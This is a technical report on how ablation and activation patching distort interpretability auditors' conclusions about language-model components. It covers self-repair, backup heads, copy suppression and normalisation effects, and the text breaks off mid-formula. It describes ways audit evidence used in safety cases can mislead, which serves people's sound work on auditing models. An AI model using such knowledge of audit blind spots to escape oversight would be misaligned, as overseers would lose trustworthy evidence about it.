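# How isolating a component from its circuit distorts what auditors conclude about it

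## What does it mean to isolate a component of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and scores every possible next word or word fragment. Training, rather than a programmer, determines its computation by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the scores are good. Anyone who wants to know how the model arrives at a particular answer therefore has to take the trained network apart. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this by trying to trace a behaviour to a circuit, a small set of the model's components and their connections that supposedly produces it. Auditors use the same tools to examine models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour.

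Most of those tools isolate part of the model. An auditor removes a component, replaces its output with a different one, or runs a small circuit with the rest of the model disabled, and then measures what changed. But the components of a model depend on one another. Removing one changes what the rest of the model computes, a substituted output has effects of its own, and a component's influence can vary with what the others are doing. A measurement on an isolated component can therefore misstate its role in the intact model, in ways that depend on how the model is built.

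### One prompt through GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, runs the model on the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, here 16 words and punctuation marks plus a marker at the start, and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers that also encodes its position. Each vector starts a residual stream, a running sum to which every head and MLP layer adds a vector computed from the sum so far. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication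 channel that does no processing itself.

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. A head attends to a token when that token's position gets a large weight. The head then takes the weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add, so a single head's contribution can be considered separately. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes the stream at each position separately through a set of neurons with a nonlinear response.

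After the last layer, a normalisation step takes the stream at the last token, "to", subtracts the mean of its numbers and divides the results by their spread. An unembedding matrix then converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. "Mary" gets 18.09 and "John" gets 15.35. The logit difference is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Here it is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John".

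Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because it is unaffected by anything that raises both names' scores equally. But it can also rise because the wrong answer's score fell, which may happen when an intervention damages the model indiscriminately.

Because the stream is a sum, the logit difference splits into shares:

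logit difference = (u(Mary) − u(John)) · (embedding + sum of head outputs + sum of MLP outputs) / s + constant

Here u(Mary) and u(John) are the two names' vectors in the unembedding matrix, and s is the divisor from the final normalisation. Each head and MLP layer has its own term, but the divisor depends on the whole sum, so changing one component can rescale the terms of all the others. In GPT-2 small, the constant shifts the logit difference by about one towards "John", whatever the prompt. The tutorial cancels this shift by running each sentence twice, with each name in turn as the right answer.

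### Removing, keeping and reading

In this report, a component is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space (the space of the model's internal vectors). The simplest way to isolate a component is to remove it and leave the rest of the model running. If the model no longer shows the behaviour being studied, the component was necessary for that behaviour on the prompts tested.

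An attention head or MLP layer only adds a vector to the residual stream, so removing it means replacing that vector with another. Researchers call this ablation, and their choice of replacement can change what they conclude about the same component. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input.

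Everything after the ablated component then recomputes from the altered stream. The resulting change in the answer's score is the component's total effect, which includes the effects of any changes in later heads and MLP layers.

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one input but replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another. Suppose the clean prompt is the one above and the corrupted prompt ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which makes the right answer "John". In noising, the researcher patches the component's corrupted output into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the model to favor "Mary". In denoising, the researcher patches its clean output into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore that preference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour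 and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as now the default way to measure a component's importance.

TransformerLens shows that patching can locate the information that decides a model's answer. On eight prompts of this kind, the logit difference averages 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted runs. In the early layers, patching the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at the one word that differs between the two prompts, the name just before "gave", recovers nearly all of this gap. Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), the decisive information moves to the final "to", so later patches have to be made there to recover the gap.

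Noising and denoising can lead to different conclusions about the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising only one changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, noising either one breaks it, while denoising only one doesn't restore it.

Denoising can also restore the answer while important earlier components stay corrupted, because a clean output from layer 9, for example, already reflects the clean computation in layers 0 to 8. Patching in either direction finds only components that carry the difference between the two prompts. With the pair above, it would miss a component that represents that a name should come next, because this is true of both prompts.

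An auditor with a candidate circuit can reverse the removal test by keeping the circuit and ablating everything else. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applied this test to a protein model, zero-ablating every component outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit reproduced the behaviour. The result is usually scored by faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) distinguishes four tests of a whole circuit, which differ in the input and in what the researcher replaces.

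| Input | What the researcher replaces | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's outputs, with corrupted ones | The behaviour breaks |
| Corrupted | The circuit's outputs, with clean ones | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Everything outside the circuit, with corrupted outputs | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Everything outside the circuit, with clean outputs | The behaviour stays absent |

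People count it as evidence that a circuit is faithful if the behaviour returns when they restore the circuit's clean outputs in a corrupted run, or if the behaviour survives when they corrupt every connection outside the circuit. The first test lets clean information travel along connections that the circuit does not include, which the second prevents.

Researchers can also isolate a component without intervening on the model, by measuring how its output changes the scores of words in the vocabulary. For example, they can take one head's term in the sum above and calculate how much it raises the score of "Mary" relative to "John". This method, called direct logit attribution, measures the component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's score without passing through later components. The logit lens applies the same method to the whole residual stream partway through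 the model, as though the model stopped there. On the tutorial's eight prompts, the lens shows no sign of the right answer until layer 7. Attention in layer 9 then supplies almost all of the logit difference, and layers 10 and 11 reduce it.

A direct reading leaves out whatever later layers would do with the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an open-weight model deeper than GPT-2 small. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens reads the layer 20 state at the token "Tower" and ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. But patching the same state into a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

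### The running example: indirect object identification

The sentence about John and Mary is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives the object, when the giver's name has already appeared twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

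They then worked backwards from the logits, looking at each step for heads that directly influenced the ones they had already found. Their method, path patching, replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and freezes the other heads so that the change reaches only a chosen target. The MLP layers in between still recompute, so the influence they call "direct" can pass through those layers.

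The final circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In the table, L9H6 stands for head 6 in layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Role in the John and Mary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
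| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry that signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
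| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over the copying of "Mary" when the name movers are ablated |

Induction heads normally continue repeated sequences by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". They depend on the previous token heads, which record at "B" that "A" came before it. In the IOI circuit, both kinds of head work together to flag a repeated name.

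The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, John. These heads pass on two signals, one for where the first "John" stands and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from sentences with one signal or both altered, and found that a simple sum fits the results with a mean error of 7%:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

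Each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

The negative name movers are the odd part of the circuit because they lower the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model less confident, and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more exact account of one of these heads, L10H7. When earlier layers already favour a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression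 accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect across a replica of GPT-2's training text. In IOI sentences, the word that earlier layers favour is the correct answer, so the same mechanism lowers the correct answer's score.

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of the model partly offset the effect of ablating a component. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads using an admittedly arbitrary threshold on their effect after the name movers were ablated. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

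The 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit keep 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. This isolates the circuit only from the other attention heads, because the 12 MLP layers, the normalisation steps and the embeddings still run. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first does little harm, but ablating all of them together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

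Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, largely because its discoverers ablated heads in groups as well as individually. The roles in the table are from GPT-2 small. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that a few heads also act directly on the logits, but some of them do not attend to the names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues have since patched heads on the same task in larger and newer models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but they took their head labels from the 2022 study of GPT-2 small.

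### What an auditor may conclude

Auditors use isolation experiments to support claims, often as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Four such claims are common.

1. This component causes the behaviour. The auditor has broken the behaviour by ablating the component, or restored it by patching. The claim is false if the intervention produced the effect itself, through an abnormal substitute vector or a route that natural inputs never activate.
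2. This component does not matter. Here an ablation has left the behaviour unchanged. That is the wrong conclusion if other components made up for the loss.
3. Removing this component removes the behaviour. This is a claim about the edited model, and it fails if that model can still produce the behaviour by another route, on prompts or under conditions that the auditor did not test.
4. This circuit is the whole explanation. The usual ground is a high faithfulness score, but the claim is false if the intact model also relies on components outside the circuit.

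## What does the rest of the model do when a component is removed?

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any copies of the three name movers. They ablated all three at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads were now writing the name to the output.

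Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using IOI prompts with a lower starting logit difference. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If neither group had been compensating for the other, the joint damage should have been close to that sum.

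To test whether the backup heads' increased contribution affected the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the increase had been preserving part of it. The backups also contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads did not change.

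### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

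For every attention layer and every MLP layer, they measured two effects on the score of the model's top-ranked next token:

- For the direct effect, they used direct logit attribution, with the normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact run.
- For the total effect, they used resample ablation. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they averaged over 15 other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, and outside the late layers the two measures were only weakly correlated. The total effect had been expected to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

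To find out why ablating a layer did less damage than expected, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the top token's score much more than it had in the intact model. The other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

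In the intact model, several late MLP layers lower the score of the top token. When an attention layer that had been raising that score was ablated, these MLP layers lowered it less. This also shrinks the total effect of the ablation, although no component has taken over the ablated layer's job.

A toy model from the same paper shows why the total effect cannot tell these two cases apart. Suppose the output is the sum of two components, and the first normally contributes an amount u:

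output = first component + second component

In the first case, the second component adds nothing while the first is adding u, but adds u itself when the first is ablated, so the output is u either way. In the other case, the second component always subtracts whatever the first adds, so the output is zero either way. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only in the first case is this because the second component replaces its contribution.

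McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers and compared this total compensation with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relation was tightest for attention layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all the compensation there came from MLP layers subtracting less. For ablations earlier in the network, attention layers contributed more of the compensation.

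The compensation was incomplete. Past layer 13, the slope of the line was always below one. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they matter mainly through what later layers do with their output.

### Single heads on ordinary text

These two studies left open whether self-repair was peculiar to narrow sets of prompts, or to the removal of something as large as a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They ran it on a million tokens of The Pile, the collection of text on which it was trained, and resample-ablated each head using unrelated text. They measured the effect on the logit of the token that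 actually came next, and defined self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. The ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which has a direct effect near zero, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would fall by the same amount. Instead it falls by 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

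| Change in logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | The later changes add up to nothing |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | The rest of the model made up part of the loss |
| 0 | 0.5 | It made up the whole loss |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | It overshot, and the correct token now scores higher than before |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components got worse |

Rushing and Nanda call the last outcome downstream breakage. Later components depend on the head's output, so ablating the head lowers the correct token's logit by more than the head's direct effect. Self-repair can also be negative without breakage. If a head normally lowers the correct token's logit by 0.5 and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3, because the rest of the model has offset part of the gain.

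The formula gives only a net figure, so a head whose removal triggers 0.4 of repair and 0.4 of breakage would score zero, the same as a head whose removal triggers no response. Such cancellation seems to be common on a small scale. Rushing and Nanda estimated that about 40% of neurons in the final MLP layer of four models changed slightly after an ablation, in directions that largely cancelled.

For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablating the head hurt performance less, on average over the million tokens, than its direct effect would predict. The same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, mostly for heads in the later layers. Because a typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, the comparison between models used the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

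Two heads in Pythia-410M, L22H11 and L20H6, appeared self-repaired on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For L20H14 in the same model, the damage from ablation had no clear relation to the head's direct effect, even on tokens where that effect was large, possibly because the rest of the model repairs this head almost completely. Rushing and Nanda also warn against quoting a single percentage for self-repair, because the direct effect is close to zero on most tokens and dividing by it gives extremely large fractions.

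When a component is removed, later components respond only because their inputs have changed, each according to its own weights. Nothing makes those responses add up to the missing amount, which helps explain why the repair is so uneven. Which components respond also depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most repair and listed, for each one, the ten neurons in the last MLP layer that contributed most to it. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of those tokens.

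When a head is ablated, the rest of the model can make up for more than the head contributed. This is possible because part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which rescales every score in the model, including the large part that the head never supplied.

Rushing and Nanda also saw some of the IOI circuit's backup heads copying names on ordinary text in the intact model. "Backup" therefore describes these heads' role on IOI sentences and may not describe what they do elsewhere.

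They also caution that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce, so some of what looks like repair in their results may be an accidental reaction to that state. Their method measures only changes in direct effects, so they would not count it as repair if a later head rebuilt lost information for other components to use without writing to the output itself.

### Larger and newer models

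Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how self-repair changes with model size, using the IOI task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zero-ablated heads that copy the correct name until they had removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured the loss in logit difference, first with the rest of the model free to change and then with the main backup heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model.

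| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share repaired | Loss with backups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative loss means that the model favoured the right name more strongly after the ablation than before it. This happened in all three smaller models, while the two largest compensated for only about a third of the damage. An auditor who learned from Pythia-1B to treat ablation results as gross underestimates of a component's importance would overcorrect in Pythia-12B. Each size has only one trained model, but Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in OPT, another family of open models.

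The larger models still have backups. Freezing them in Pythia-12B raised the loss by 0.30, although the net change in the direct contributions of its attention heads was only 0.07. Other changes may be cancelling much of what the backups add. The backup work is also spread across more heads, with 34 needed to supply at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads in Pythia-12B, compared with one in Pythia-1B. In the smallest model, freezing the backups made little difference because most of the repair came from heads that normally lower the right name's score and lowered it less after the removal.

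Across model families, size alone does not determine how the rest of the model responds. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 0.97 logits after ten heads were ablated, and just over half of this recovery came from components outside the group that normally opposes the answer.

Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair without removing anything. They used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Self-repair therefore does not depend on replacing a head's output with an artificial value, which partly addresses the concern that ablation itself creates it.

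In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models newer than Pythia, which dates from 2023. They tested chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the verdict. When they reversed the signal in those neurons, certain later neurons changed in the opposite direction. One in Gemma-2-9B had been pushing against the correct verdict and now supported it. They argue that such neurons were opposing the signal all along and that nothing new switches on.

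*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of opposition in models with no components removed. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs is about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The strength of the reversal depends on the earlier layer's output. Removing a layer should therefore also weaken the correction that follows it, so the measured damage would understate what the layer had written. GPT-2, the model with the best-studied circuit, does not show this pattern, so it may be a poor guide to this effect in other models.

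Other recent work corrupts the input instead of the model's components. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts, or mixed in irrelevant sentences, without changing the right answer. The five models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, often still answered correctly, though less often as the corruption increased.

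Garg and Beck then patched clean activations into the corrupted runs. The patches mattered most at the corrupted words in early layers, then at the intact words in later layers, and finally at the position where the model answers. They also trained a small attention-only model on clean number sequences. This model also recovered from corrupted sequences, and ablating all eight heads in any one layer barely changed its accuracy on average.

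They treat a model's recovery from a corrupted prompt as related to self-repair but distinct from it, since a corrupted prompt enters through the model's normal input and an ablation does not. This recovery still matters for activation patching, because if the model can already recover the answer from the corrupted prompt, patching in a clean activation restores little, and an important component can look unimportant.

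All of these ablation results come from research models or models with open weights, and none from the leading commercial systems of 2026.

### How a ranking by ablation goes wrong

Suppose an auditor wants to know which components produce an answer, and ranks them by how far the logit difference falls when each one is ablated alone. The intact model has a logit difference of 3. Component P supplies 2 of this. Component B supplies nothing while P is working, but supplies 2 if P is ablated. Component N never affects the answer.

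| Ablated | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | – |
| P | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| N | 3 | 0 |
| P and N | 3 | 0 |
| P and B | 1 | 2 |

All three components tie for last in the ranking. It underrates P because B makes up for the loss, and it underrates B because B is inactive until P is removed. If B replaced only 1.5 of the 2 logits, P would score 0.5, a quarter of what it contributes, and B would still score zero. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activity, gradients and ablation effects if the auditor measures each one only in the intact model.

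Ablating a real backup head alone usually has some effect, but single ablations are still a poor way to find backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small, excluding the name movers, by the effect of ablating each one alone, and checked how well the ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest. The ranking scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same problem occurs outside IOI. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied transformers on a sorting task and found a group of components where ablating one alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while ablating the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports similarly non-additive damage for groups of induction heads in six models from three families. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads are not self-repaired. These can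 both be true, because several heads can share a function without any of them changing its direct effect when another is removed.

Ranking by direct effect avoids the problem with P but creates others. It would miss the early layers of Chinchilla 7B, which affect the output almost entirely through later layers, and it would count the full effect of a layer even when the next layer partly erases it. It would also miss B, which contributes nothing in the intact model. When a model uses a head with a large direct effect but can fully compensate for its removal, Rushing and Nanda doubt that the head has a single "true" importance.

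How much this repair matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about its effect on the search for circuits, because the search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair, and most mistakes involve borderline components. But Rushing and Nanda add that on narrow sets of prompts, the model can make up for all of the lost effect or even overcompensate. Audits often use prompts written to test one behaviour, such as the IOI sentences. On those sentences, removing the three heads that contributed most to the answer reduced the model's logit difference by only about a tenth.

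## What causes the compensation?

Later parts of the model can offset the loss of a component in several ways, and what a small drop in the answer's score means depends on which one occurred. If another head makes up for the ablated head's contribution, the ablation understates the role that head played in the intact model. But if a later component was already cancelling most of the head's output, the head's net contribution was small, and the ablation measured it correctly. Compensation can also occur without a response from any head or neuron.

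### Normalisation rescales what is left

A model's final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation shortens the stream, S gets smaller, which makes the scores larger.

Rushing and Nanda worked out the size of this effect for the simplest case, a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel. No head or neuron comes after such a head, so only the normalisation can respond to its loss. Write r for the final residual stream, u for the correct token's vector in the unembedding matrix, and d for the change in the head's output. The other steps of the normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only the division:

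logit before = r · u / S

logit after = (r + d) · u / S′ = (S/S′) × (r · u / S + d · u / S)

Inside the bracket, r · u / S is the old logit and d · u / S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit, and the loss of the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

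The size of the rescaling's effect depends heavily on what the researcher measures. Rescaling increases the logit difference between two tokens by only 2%, or about 0.07 on IOI sentences, where GPT-2 small's mean logit difference is 3.56. An auditor who tracks the logit difference between two close candidates will see much less of this repair than one who tracks a single logit.

S usually falls because removing a head's output shortens the stream. When a head pushes strongly towards the right answer, other components probably do too, so the head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. A replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the lost length.

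Rushing and Nanda checked this on L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M that they picked because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above one for 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. In another last-layer head of the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, however, all three kinds of ablation changed the divisor by similar amounts.

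It is harder to say how much self-repair comes from normalisation overall. The usual figure is up to about 30%. For each token, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect and capped the result between 0 and 100%. They then averaged over tokens and got around 30% in many layers of several models. Strictly, this is a share of the head's direct effect, although they also describe it as a share of self-repair. The cap also makes the figure harder to interpret, since an average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the loss on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They treat the number as a sign that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement.

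Normalisation does not explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues measured how much more removing each head changed GPT-2 small's output once the name movers had been removed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation divisors frozen at their values from the intact run. The eight backup heads kept about 80% of their increase, while the average increase for the other heads dropped below zero.

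### Neurons that stop erasing

The late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B lower the score of the top token, but by less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced the same behaviour to individual neurons in other models. They use the term "erasure" when a later component partly cancels an earlier component's output in response to that output. The term does not cover cases where a third component independently causes both the output and the cancellation.

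Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a word's logit, and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula for self-repair counts the 0.7 difference as repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. The 0.3 drop is a fair measure of what the head and the neuron's response to it together added to the intact model.

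Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11, an attention head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the 2% of tokens where that layer compensated most for the ablation, they found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. On most of these tokens, the neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole was almost always raising that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's opposite effect.

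A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head L30H8, the neuron that repaired most in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect for more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the neurons that compensated most for an ablation were typically ones that lower the correct token's logit in the intact model. In Llama-7B, this was true only of the neuron that compensated most, so weaker suppression of the correct token does not fully explain how the model's MLP layer responds to an ablation.

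### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too. One example that researchers understand in detail is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the IOI circuit's two negative name movers. By layer 10, two of the name movers have written "Mary" into the residual stream at the final "to". L10H7 builds its query from that stream, and the query matches the key at the earlier "Mary". The head therefore attends there and lowers the score for "Mary".

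McDougall and colleagues found both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. They gave the head a query made from the unembedding vector of one word, as though the model were predicting that word, and compared it with the keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of words, the best match was the word itself. They also calculated how the head would change the scores of all words if it attended to a given word. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten whose scores fell most.

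This mechanism produces self-repair without any change to the head itself. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the stream predicts "Mary" less strongly. L10H7 then attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the score for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total change in direct effect among the later heads.

Unlike negative heads, backup heads raise the score of the name they attend to, but they attend to it less when the name movers are already copying it. Once the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and raise its score more. This increase and the negative heads' weaker suppression both push the logit difference up after the ablation.

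To find out what in the name movers' output these heads respond to, McDougall and colleagues removed the most obvious candidate, the direction that raises the score of "Mary", before the output reached the later heads. Most of the backups behaved much as before, so some other part of the output must control them. The researchers could not say what that part represents. Even L10H7's attention depended slightly more on the rest of the output than on the "Mary" direction. Copy suppression therefore describes well what the negative heads do, but explains only part of what triggers them.

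The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's score, L11H10 has less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 therefore tends to make L11H10 suppress more, which hides some of L10H7's effect.

Other models also show signs of copy suppression, though nobody has worked out the mechanism there in the same detail. In GPT-2 medium, the same test on the weights picked out two of the three heads that most lower the correct name's score on the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

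### Opposition that was there all along

Erasure neurons and copy-suppressing heads both work against other components before anyone intervenes, and ablating those components only reduces this opposition. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works this way and has a single explanation, "a gain already present before any ablation". Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have one.

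In an ordinary ablation, a researcher measures a later component twice, before and after removing a signal. These two measurements cannot show whether the component switched on when the signal was lost or had been responding in proportion to it all along. To tell which, the researcher has to weaken the signal gradually.

Ahmad and colleagues did this with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the claimed fact. They set the activation of each model's "core" neurons, the one or two that carry most of its verdict, according to a dose, written λ:

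activation = midpoint − (λ/2) × (activation on the partner statement − activation on this statement)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements. Suppose a neuron activates at 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, which supports neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, which inverts the signal. An ordinary ablation is also equivalent to some dose on this scale, but the researcher does not choose which one.

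At each dose, they measured how much a later component was contributing to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core neurons were at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead over the wrong one fell. This fall is the component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it works against it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

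E(λ) = own + γλ

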